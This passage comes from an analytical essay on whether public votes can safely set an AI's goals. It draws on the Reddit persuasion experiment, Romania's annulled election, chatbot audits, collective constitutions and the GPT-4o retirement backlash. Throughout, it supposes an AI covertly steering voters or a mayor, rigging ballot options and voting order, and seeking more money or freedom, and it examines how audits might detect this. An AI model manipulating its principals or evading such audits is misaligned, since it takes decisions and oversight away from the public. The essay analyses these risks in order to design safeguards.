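*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary of the experiment's first four months, reports that users never raised the concern that an AI had written the comments. Reddit did remove 21 of the 34 accounts, though Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded*, note that the order of events is unclear. Reddit could have spotted fake accounts without spotting the campaign, and its top lawyer said the company learned of the experiment only after it had ended, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The forum's users found out in late April 2025, about five months after the experiment began, because the researchers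 disclosed it, which an AI that wanted to steer a vote would have no reason to do.

Still, 1,783 comments is a small campaign. Even if nobody objected to any of them, the true rate of objections could be as high as one in 600. At that rate, 77,500 conversations would produce about 130 objections, which a journalist might well hear about. People also notice quickly when an AI changes in an obvious way for everyone at once, as with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

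### Romania's annulled election

In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with nearly 23% of the vote. Polls had shown him at about 5%, according to International IDEA's *Presidential Elections, 4 and 18 May 2025*. The intelligence services took their suspicions to the country's defence council within days, and the president made them public on 4 December, according to Verfassungsblog (2024). The Constitutional Court had confirmed the result on 2 December. It annulled the election on 6 December, two days before the run-off, according to the Venice Commission (2025), which advises European governments on constitutional law.

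The published files described more than 25,000 TikTok accounts working together (Šlerka and Stănoiu, *How TikTok Almost Won the Presidency for Romania’s Far-Right Candidate*, 2024) and about €1 million that a businessman had spent promoting Georgescu on the platform (OSW, *Romania*, 2024). Georgescu had declared zero campaign spending. The court's grounds for annulling the election included this undeclared money, unlabelled election material, and the non-transparent use of digital technologies and AI (Dobrescu, *Annulment of the electoral process*, 2025).

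Romanian authorities found signs of a campaign in less than two weeks, but two years later nobody has shown how many votes it changed. In September 2025 prosecutors described a Russian-linked network with over 2,000 Facebook pages, AI-generated content and copies of real news sites. Green European Journal's *The Unfinished Story of Romania’s Annulled Election* points out that neither the prosecutors' report nor the court's ruling shows that the campaign affected how people voted. The runner-up had also campaigned against the political establishment, which suggests that many Romanians wanted such a candidate anyway.

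Officials still disagree about how to describe the case. In November 2026 the presidency conceded that the court's evidence had been incomplete, but said later checks had confirmed it and a rise from 3% in the polls to 23% made the effect evident, according to Rachieru's *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report on the annulment* (2026). Three days later President Nicușor Dan said the reason for the annulment was undeclared spending, not Russian influence, according to Popescu's *Nicușor Dan* (2026). He then explained that this concerned only the legal grounds and didn't rule out a Russian attempt to manipulate the election, according to ACTMedia's *Decision to annul elections was not based directly on Russian interference* (2026). Prosecutors have opened a criminal file on the annulment after 600 complaints, according to Marin's *Parchetul General confirmă că a deschis un dosar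 penal* (2026).

The jump of 18 to 20 points in Romania was about six times the sampling error of an ordinary poll, so it needed explaining. But its size doesn't show whether TikTok, Russia or anger at the establishment caused it, and a one-point shift would have raised no alarm. The Romanian campaign also ran mostly in the open, on accounts that investigators could count afterwards, whereas an AI that talks to voters in private leaves most of the evidence on its operator's computers.

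### Auditing the answers

It's easier to check what an AI tells people than how it changed their votes, because an auditor can ask it the same question as often as needed. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026) reports that, before Brazil's 2026 elections, the campaign group Ekō found that Meta AI, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok gave users false information and recommended candidates, in breach of electoral law. In the United States, Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups* tracks chatbots' answers about the midterm races every day and has collected 274,931 of them.

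Such audits collect the answers a chatbot gives to a stranger, but chatbots increasingly remember their users and may answer a resident differently. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026), a Princeton team recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states in the last days before the midterms. A browser extension sent political questions through each person's own account, twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Two AI models then rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without being told which had used memory.

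With memory on, answers moved toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and the tilt seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. The researchers found no substantial difference in sources or tone, so someone reading a single answer would have seen little sign of the tilt. The researchers could detect such a small tilt with so few people because each person served as their own comparison.

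Much of this tilt should cancel out across an electorate, as with other mirroring of users' views. A slant toward the same side for every user would appear in answers both with and without memory, so comparing the two can't reveal it. The raters' scores might reveal it if the raters don't share the slant, though one of the two raters was itself an OpenAI model.

Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* that chatbots change without notice and most answers vanish, so nobody can find out what a chatbot would have told a voter last month. Their system asks the same questions about hundreds of topics every week. It recorded GPT-5 refusing more prompts about abortion while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, then returning to normal a week later. They don't claim to know why, but a one-off audit would probably have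 missed the change.

To test for steering, auditors would also want a random sample of real conversations. If an AI slipped an argument for the port into one conversation in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 would contain at least one example 95% of the time. Steering is harder to recognise when the argument is true, so auditors would need enough examples to compare what different residents heard. They would need to see the instructions the company gives the model to tell a deliberate policy from an accident.

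Companies provided only part of this in 2026. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes in-house teams that look for misuse, regular public reports on what they find, and a political bias test that the company runs on its own models. The measures don't include giving outside auditors access to conversations. The misuse teams look for customers who use ChatGPT to deceive voters, which wouldn't catch a model that was steering voters by itself. Anthropic has published its test of political even-handedness for anyone to run, but Metaxa and Engler describe companies as inconsistent in disclosing changes to models' default instructions. There is also no agreed test to apply, according to *Polistemics* (2026), which proposes one.

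The law did little to fill the gap. OpenAI supports two bills in the US Congress, one against deceptive AI content about federal candidates and one that would require voluntary guidelines to be issued for election offices. As OpenAI describes them, neither would give auditors access to conversations. In December 2024, the European Commission began investigating TikTok over the Romanian election under the EU's law on online platforms, and it had not finished well into 2026.

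Sampling conversations would take away some of voters' privacy. People tell chatbots about their health, money and politics, and removing names may not protect them. The Zurich researchers had an AI guess people's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. An archive of residents' chats would therefore help anyone who wanted to steer them. The Princeton team let participants read every answer and hide any part before sharing it. This protects participants well, but the sample may lack the most revealing passages. A company could instead run the auditors' tests on its own computers and release only totals, much as Sharma and colleagues did with Claude conversations. The auditors would then have to trust the company to run the tests honestly.

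### What a mayor's records would show

A mayor can give an auditor the full record of their conversations with the AI without exposing anyone else's. If the AI steers often, the auditor will probably be able to tell from that record. Suppose the mayor changed course 100 times after consulting the AI, and 65 of the changes gave the AI more money or freedom. If each change were as likely to do this as not, a result that lopsided would occur by chance less than once in 500 times. An auditor couldn't find such a pattern in a single decision about a port.

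The mayor would struggle to notice a gradual change. Suppose the mayor rates the port every month, and the ratings vary randomly with a standard deviation of 5 points. Two ratings would have to differ by about 14 points to stand out, roughly the change the AI produced in one conversation in the contest with expert persuaders. A drift of one point a month could go on for more than a year before it stood out. The mayor also has no control group, so even a clear change might just come from learning more about ports.

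Steering would be easier to notice if the principal wrote down their view and their reasons for it before consulting the AI. An adviser could then ask what had changed and whether the new reasons hold up. The adviser would need sources other than the AI, because people are poor at noticing an AI's false claims and the AI may also have written the briefings.

### Undoing the decision

A mayor who discovers the steering can reverse the order the next morning, unless the town has already signed contracts, but voters have to wait for a new vote. Romania re-ran its presidential election in May 2025, five months after annulling the original vote.

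One advantage of waiting is that the effects of persuasion fade. If a new vote came ten months later and only a seventh of the effect survived, as in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, a one-point shift would shrink to about 0.15 points. If the AI had stopped steering voters by then, the new vote could undo most of its influence without anyone working out whose minds it had changed.

But a court needs grounds to order one, and it needs them quickly. The Venice Commission recommends allowing three to five days to challenge an election result and another three to five for the first ruling, though it allows longer for disputes about campaigning and money. The Romanian prosecutors published their findings ten months after the vote.

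The commission sets a high bar for annulling an election. Irregularities must raise "genuine and objective doubts" about the result, but nobody has to prove that they changed it. The commission also says in its *Urgent Report on the cancellation of election results by Constitutional Courts* that such rulings must not rest solely on classified intelligence, because nobody outside could check them.

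A high bar for annulling a vote makes sense if steering is rare. Suppose an AI steers 20 out of every 1,000 public votes, and courts annul a vote whenever a test with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate is positive. They would annul 16 of the steered votes and 49 of the 980 honest ones, so about three in four annulments would cancel an honest result. Losing sides would also have a strong reason to demand the test. In a poll taken shortly after the Romanian annulment, 62% of respondents called it a bad decision, and Georgescu's supporters have campaigned ever since on the claim that the election was stolen. A false alarm does much less harm when a mayor is the one deciding, because the mayor can look at the port again with other advice and confirm the order a week later.

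## What follows for an AI that takes its values from a vote?

An AI can change the result of a vote without changing anyone's mind. Suppose residents prefer the wetland to the port by 51% to 49%, and the council asks the AI to draft the ballot paper. The AI lists two versions of the wetland plan, one with a visitor centre and one without. Wetland supporters split 26 to 25 between them, and the port wins with 49%.

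The order of voting can matter too. Say the town adds a third option, a small marina, and its residents fall into three equal groups.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Port | Wetland | Marina |
| 2 | Wetland | Marina | Port |
| 3 | Marina | Port | Wetland |

Two thirds of the town prefer the port to the wetland, two thirds prefer the wetland to the marina, and two thirds prefer the marina to the port. If the town votes on two of the options and then votes between the winner and the third, the third wins, so an AI that sets the order of the votes also chooses the result.

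Neither trick works on a mayor with a settled ranking, who would choose the same option from any list in any order. In this respect a public is easier to steer than a single principal. The two are about equally easy to steer if the AI leaves out an option or gets to decide afterwards what "protect the wetland where practical" requires.

### A constitution from public votes

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the American public to write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trains its models partly with a constitution, a list of principles that a model uses to judge its own answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes how 1,002 adults used Polis, an online tool, to vote on proposed principles and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers trained one model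 on the public's principles and an otherwise identical one on Anthropic's.

The researchers had to make many choices that the votes couldn't settle. They started with 21 statements of their own, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. They then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They ruled out as irrelevant a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because a constitution alone can't enable a model to do that. The reason is sensible, but excluding the proposal kept a serious question from the voters.

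To rank what remained, the researchers used a score called group-aware consensus. Polis sorts participants into groups that vote alike, in this case two, and multiplies the estimated rates of agreement:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B).

The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72 and narrowly miss the cut-off, while one with 86% support in both would score 0.74 and be included. The researchers then merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions to the model.

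*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that the process is still a kind of majority rule. But the score gives each group something close to a veto, since a statement with 95% support in one group and 50% in the other gets only 0.475. The drawback is that contested principles drop out, and the company or the model has to settle those questions. The public's constitution also didn't rank its principles, so the model had to decide what to do when two conflicted.

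Nothing suggests that the researchers steered the result. They set the moderation rules in advance and published the data, and they argue that their opening statements made little difference because mainly the first voters would have seen them. The resulting model showed less social bias than its twin on all nine dimensions tested and did about as well in language and mathematics. But people moderated, merged and reworded the statements. An AI doing the same work, with a stake in the outcome, could have changed the constitution without changing any votes.

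### An AI that writes the group's statement

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, does summarise people's views for them. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of it with 5,734 people in Britain. Members of a small group, usually five, each wrote a private opinion on a political question. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. A simulated election then selected the drafts that went to the group. Members ranked these and criticised the winner, and the machine revised it. The election used a rule under which near-identical drafts can't split the vote, so the visitor-centre trick would fail.

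Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of trained but non-professional human mediators by 56% to 44%. They also moved closer to agreement, with the larger side's lead growing by about eight points on average, while it didn't change in groups that only read each other's opinions. The statements don't seem to have ignored minorities. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their views had a weight of 0.36 in the revised statements.

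The most interesting results for steering come from a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for encouraging national pride rose from 42% to 57%. Both minority views became majority views, although the machine was trained only to write statements that people would endorse. A vote held after such a session could have the opposite result from one held before it.

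Tessler and colleagues checked whether a slant in the machine's statements had caused the shifts. Groups that received more statements leaning one way were not significantly more likely to move that way (p = 0.15). The shifts also didn't follow one political direction, which makes a simple bias less likely. But the test measured only which side a statement took, so it wouldn't detect an AI that gave a fair-sounding summary and left out the strongest argument on one side. Participants couldn't easily detect this either, because they didn't see each other's opinions and could check only how the statement treated their own.

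*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the machine had no role in informing people, which limits its influence. It could still decide what people argue about next. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests that the machine's statements might set out where a group agrees and disagrees, as an agenda for later talks or votes. If the AI reported that the town agreed on growth and disagreed only about the size of the port, the wetland would be left off the ballot. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a separate objection from Volpe, who argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, since Habermas didn't hold that discussion should aim at consensus.

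### Public input in 2025 and 2026

AI played a larger part in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), which compared public opinion with the company's Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

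OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the answers that participants ranked. Participants never read the Spec or proposed a topic. OpenAI then tried two ways of turning their rankings into amendments. In one, a researcher drafted changes and a model checked whether participants' comments supported them. In the other, a model drafted changes and tested whether they brought the AI ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. OpenAI's staff adopted some proposals and rejected or postponed others, but did not ask participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant. The company acknowledges this and says that a process with so many automated parts may not offer enough legitimacy.

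Some exercises only measure opinion. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025 and plans to repeat the survey regularly. The survey doesn't bind the company, but it could provide a useful baseline. With two simple random samples of that size, the smallest detectable shift in opinion would be about 0.6 percentage points, compared with about 4.4 for two ordinary polls of 1,000 people. The real threshold would be somewhat higher because the survey weights its answers. Repeating the survey also wouldn't show why opinion had moved.

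Newer projects let AI agents take part on people's behalf. *Habermolt* (2026) explains that an AI mediator can handle thousands of opinions, but people have limited time to read and write. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had agents interview the people they represented and then debate with one another, while another AI wrote the policy. In 1,000 simulated debates about rules for swarms of AI agents, the participants always reached agreement in the earliest possible round. Disagreement persisted only when the researchers had them divide a fixed budget among four priorities instead. Loose wording seems to have satisfied everyone, which would leave the real decision to whoever applied the policy.

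The researchers then ran 5,947 simulated budget debates and measured influence by how close the final budget came to what each simulated person wanted. If someone wanted to split the money 40/30/20/10 among four priorities and the group settled on 25 for each, the similarity was 80 points out of 100, because 20 points of the budget had moved. The final budget was closer to what a person wanted when their agent was told to write at greater length, cooperate less or state numbers, and when it spoke later. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those running on the other four models tested, and agents running on Mistral Large had less. If some residents could afford a better model, giving each resident one agent would not give them equal influence.

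A further 746 people tried the process themselves. They rated it as fairer than giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone, but less fair than taking part in person. Using agents closed 82% of the gap between the single AI and taking part in person on perceived fairness, and 68% on satisfaction. Taking part evidently keeps most of its appeal when an AI speaks on people's behalf, whether or not the agents have equal influence.

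### The return of GPT-4o

Users can also put pressure on a company without any formal process. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post, with 10,000 upvotes, from a user who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. OpenAI reversed the decision within days. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that the company soon made GPT-4o available by default to all paying users, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

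Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to the model and 13% a practical dependence on it. The posts came from only 381 accounts, on a service with hundreds of millions of users, so they can't show what most users wanted. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 campaign posts and reports that OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

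There is no evidence that GPT-4o tried to make people defend it. Many of its defenders had ordinary reasons, such as work they had built around the model. But unlike most ways chatbots influence opinion, attachment to a system pushes everyone who feels it towards keeping that system. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment a safety concern.

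A vote wouldn't necessarily have diluted this. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 20,000 are attached to the old model and all vote to keep it. Of the other 980,000, only 5% vote, and they favour retirement by 60% to 40%. The model is kept by 39,600 votes to 29,400, although most users would prefer to retire it. OpenAI could retire GPT-4o six months later because it had kept the decision for itself. If the vote had been binding, the company would have had to hold another vote and hope for higher turnout.

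### Which preferences should count?

If an AI can change what people want, someone has to decide which of their wants it should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with a model in which a person's reward function can change over time and the AI's actions can affect how it changes.

In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He dislikes them at first and scores the first showing −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later showing 100. An AI that maximises Bob's approval as he feels it at each moment will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences would prevent this, but if he had already been a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his preferences, the AI would try to keep him one.

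Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible answers and find a flaw in each. Here they are, applied to the town.

| Preferences that count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Those residents hold at each moment | The AI gains by converting them early |
| Those they hold at the end | Objections along the way stop counting once residents come round |
| Those they held at the start | The town can't change its mind, and the AI may still influence it |
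| Those they would have had without the AI | The AI can't help them reach better views than they would reach alone |
| Current ones, as long as the AI leaves opinion to develop as it would have without it | Almost any useful act may break the condition |
| Current ones, looking only one step ahead | The AI is less capable, and quick tricks such as clickbait still pay |
| One set that the designers consider right | Somebody has to choose it |
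| Every set residents could come to hold, all of which must prefer the AI's conduct to its absence | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

An AI that serves people's original preferences can still change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as a poet would make him hate it. An AI that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes. Asking people again every year doesn't reliably solve the opposite problem, lock-in, because someone the AI has kept in one state of mind may confirm that they like it.

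The last row of the table is the most cautious answer. Suppose residents now favour the wetland but could come to favour the port. Building the port would be worth −10 to them as they are and 10 to them as they might become, so the AI must not build it. Dredging the existing channel would be worth 2 and 3, so the AI may do that. If no such compromise exists, the AI must do nothing. Carroll and colleagues note that people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of this kind, so they don't conclude that the problem is hopeless. But they think designers must choose between building an AI that does little and judging which influence is acceptable.

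The researchers suggest that their model could extend to a group's combined preferences. Majority rule would then add a difficulty, because if the AI's goal is whatever the majority chooses, 10,001 voters out of a million can replace that goal entirely by switching sides, whereas one person's values usually change by degrees.

### Safeguards and their costs

The town could hold the vote before the AI goes into service. The AI then couldn't influence the choice, although other systems might, including an earlier model from the same company. But residents would have to decide without having seen how the AI behaves. If they later voted again to correct a mistake, the AI could influence that vote. Making the first vote final would avoid this, but it would create the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe.

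A more flexible approach is to use one AI to inform voters and another to carry out the result. The AI in the port example had a motive to persuade voters because it could score more from the port than from the wetland. An AI that scores the same whatever the town decides has no such motive, so it should also draft the ballot and summarise the debate. The town would lose some expertise, since the AI that would run the port may know most about it, but that AI could submit written evidence for everyone to read. Using two AIs does little if both run on the same model or if their makers profit from the same result.

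Keeping the AI's messages about the vote public would stop it from telling opposing camps different true things, and would make audits much easier. Judging by the 2025 experiments, replacing conversations with written messages would also remove about a third of the AI's persuasive effect. Residents would lose a patient source that answers their own questions, but the town could reduce that loss by letting the AI answer individuals only from a published set of answers. Public messages can still shift everyone in the same direction, and in some theoretical models they are enough to control a vote.

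Independent sources are important because they let residents correct a slant they all share. A town could pay for a local newspaper, an engineering report by people who don't use the AI, or a randomly selected assembly that hears witnesses. These sources protect against omissions and falsehoods as well as persuasion. But they cost money every year, and whoever decides which ones count as independent and deserve support gains some power over the vote.

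Requiring a supermajority raises the number of people an AI must win over. If the port needs 60% and starts at 49% of a million votes, the AI must switch 110,000 votes, compared with 10,001 for a simple majority. Coordinated private messages could in theory get around this, but the number of conversations needed is a serious obstacle in practice.

A supermajority rule also entrenches whatever the town chose first. Suppose the AI steers the first vote, which needs only a simple majority, and the port wins by two votes and becomes the AI's goal. Any later change needs 60% of the vote. As the persuasion fades, support for the wetland returns to about 51%, and a majority is stuck with a goal it doesn't want. Requiring 60% for the first choice too would protect whatever policy was in force before the vote. The town could also make each choice lapse after a few years unless voters renewed it, though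 it would then need a default in case they didn't.

Because persuasion fades, holding repeated votes seems to limit an AI's influence, but it works only if something keeps the AI from campaigning each time. In the earlier close vote, a one-point shift raised the port's chance from 43% to 57%. If the port must win two such votes a year apart, and chance affects each independently, its chance without steering is 19%. An AI that can steer only the first vote raises this to 25%, a gain of 6 points instead of 13. An AI that steers both raises it to 32%, a gain of 13 points again. A best-of-three rule would be worse, because an AI that steered all three votes would gain 20 points. Spacing votes out also delays every change, including good ones, and tired voters may stop turning out.

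An AI can still misread the result of a vote. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose marking each provision of an AI's constitution as settled, contested or deliberately left open, and printing the minority's wording beside the majority's where people still disagree. An AI would then find it harder to treat a narrow win as a clear instruction, and an auditor could see whether the same group lost every time. However, the document would be longer and would give the AI less definite guidance.

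Beltoff's group also simulated the process. The constitution stayed stable when half of all citizens acted in bad faith, as long as people of good faith held 75% of the seats on the deliberative body. An AI trying to steer the result would find it easier to influence that body than the citizens, because the body has far fewer members.

### Is a vote worth having anyway?

One argument for a public vote is that it is fairer than letting one person choose the AI's goals. An AI that runs a town's budget affects everyone there, so everyone should have a say in its goals. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that the task is to find principles people widely consider fair, through a process that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage. People may accept a result they dislike if they think the process was fair. By this argument, a town should prefer a vote even if it could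 prevent the AI from steering its mayor.

Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would give the decision to a representative citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, asks that any public control over AI be at least representative, transparent and accountable. Under these conditions, the fairness argument requires more than a vote, because a secret ballot on options drafted by the AI could be representative without being transparent.

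The main objection is that a steered vote lends false authority to its result. Opponents of the port can call it the mayor's mistake if an AI persuaded only the mayor, but if it persuaded the town, they have to argue against what looks like the will of the people. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* makes the related complaint that a thorough constitution written by a company appears to settle questions that should stay open to public debate. A constitution backed by public votes could give that impression even more strongly.

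The objection is strongest when the public has the least influence. Beltoft and colleagues borrow a distinction from Sherry Arnstein, who in 1969 ranked forms of participation from staged events, through non-binding consultation, to control by citizens. OpenAI's exercise was consultation, and the company described it that way. Presenting it as a public decision would have overstated its authority, even if no AI had steered anyone.

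A vote can stay fair despite some steering. If the AI shifts one vote in 100, the other 99 residents still count equally and can reject a proposal most of them hate. But if the AI can choose the winner of every close vote, it has most of the control over those decisions, and equal votes no longer give residents equal control. Residents' sense of fairness is a poor guide to how much control the AI has, since people in the experiment by Anthis and colleagues gave high fairness ratings to a method in which influence could depend on the brand of AI. A town can limit the damage by claiming less authority for each result. It can publish the margin and the losing side's case, say who drafted the options, and set a date for the next vote.
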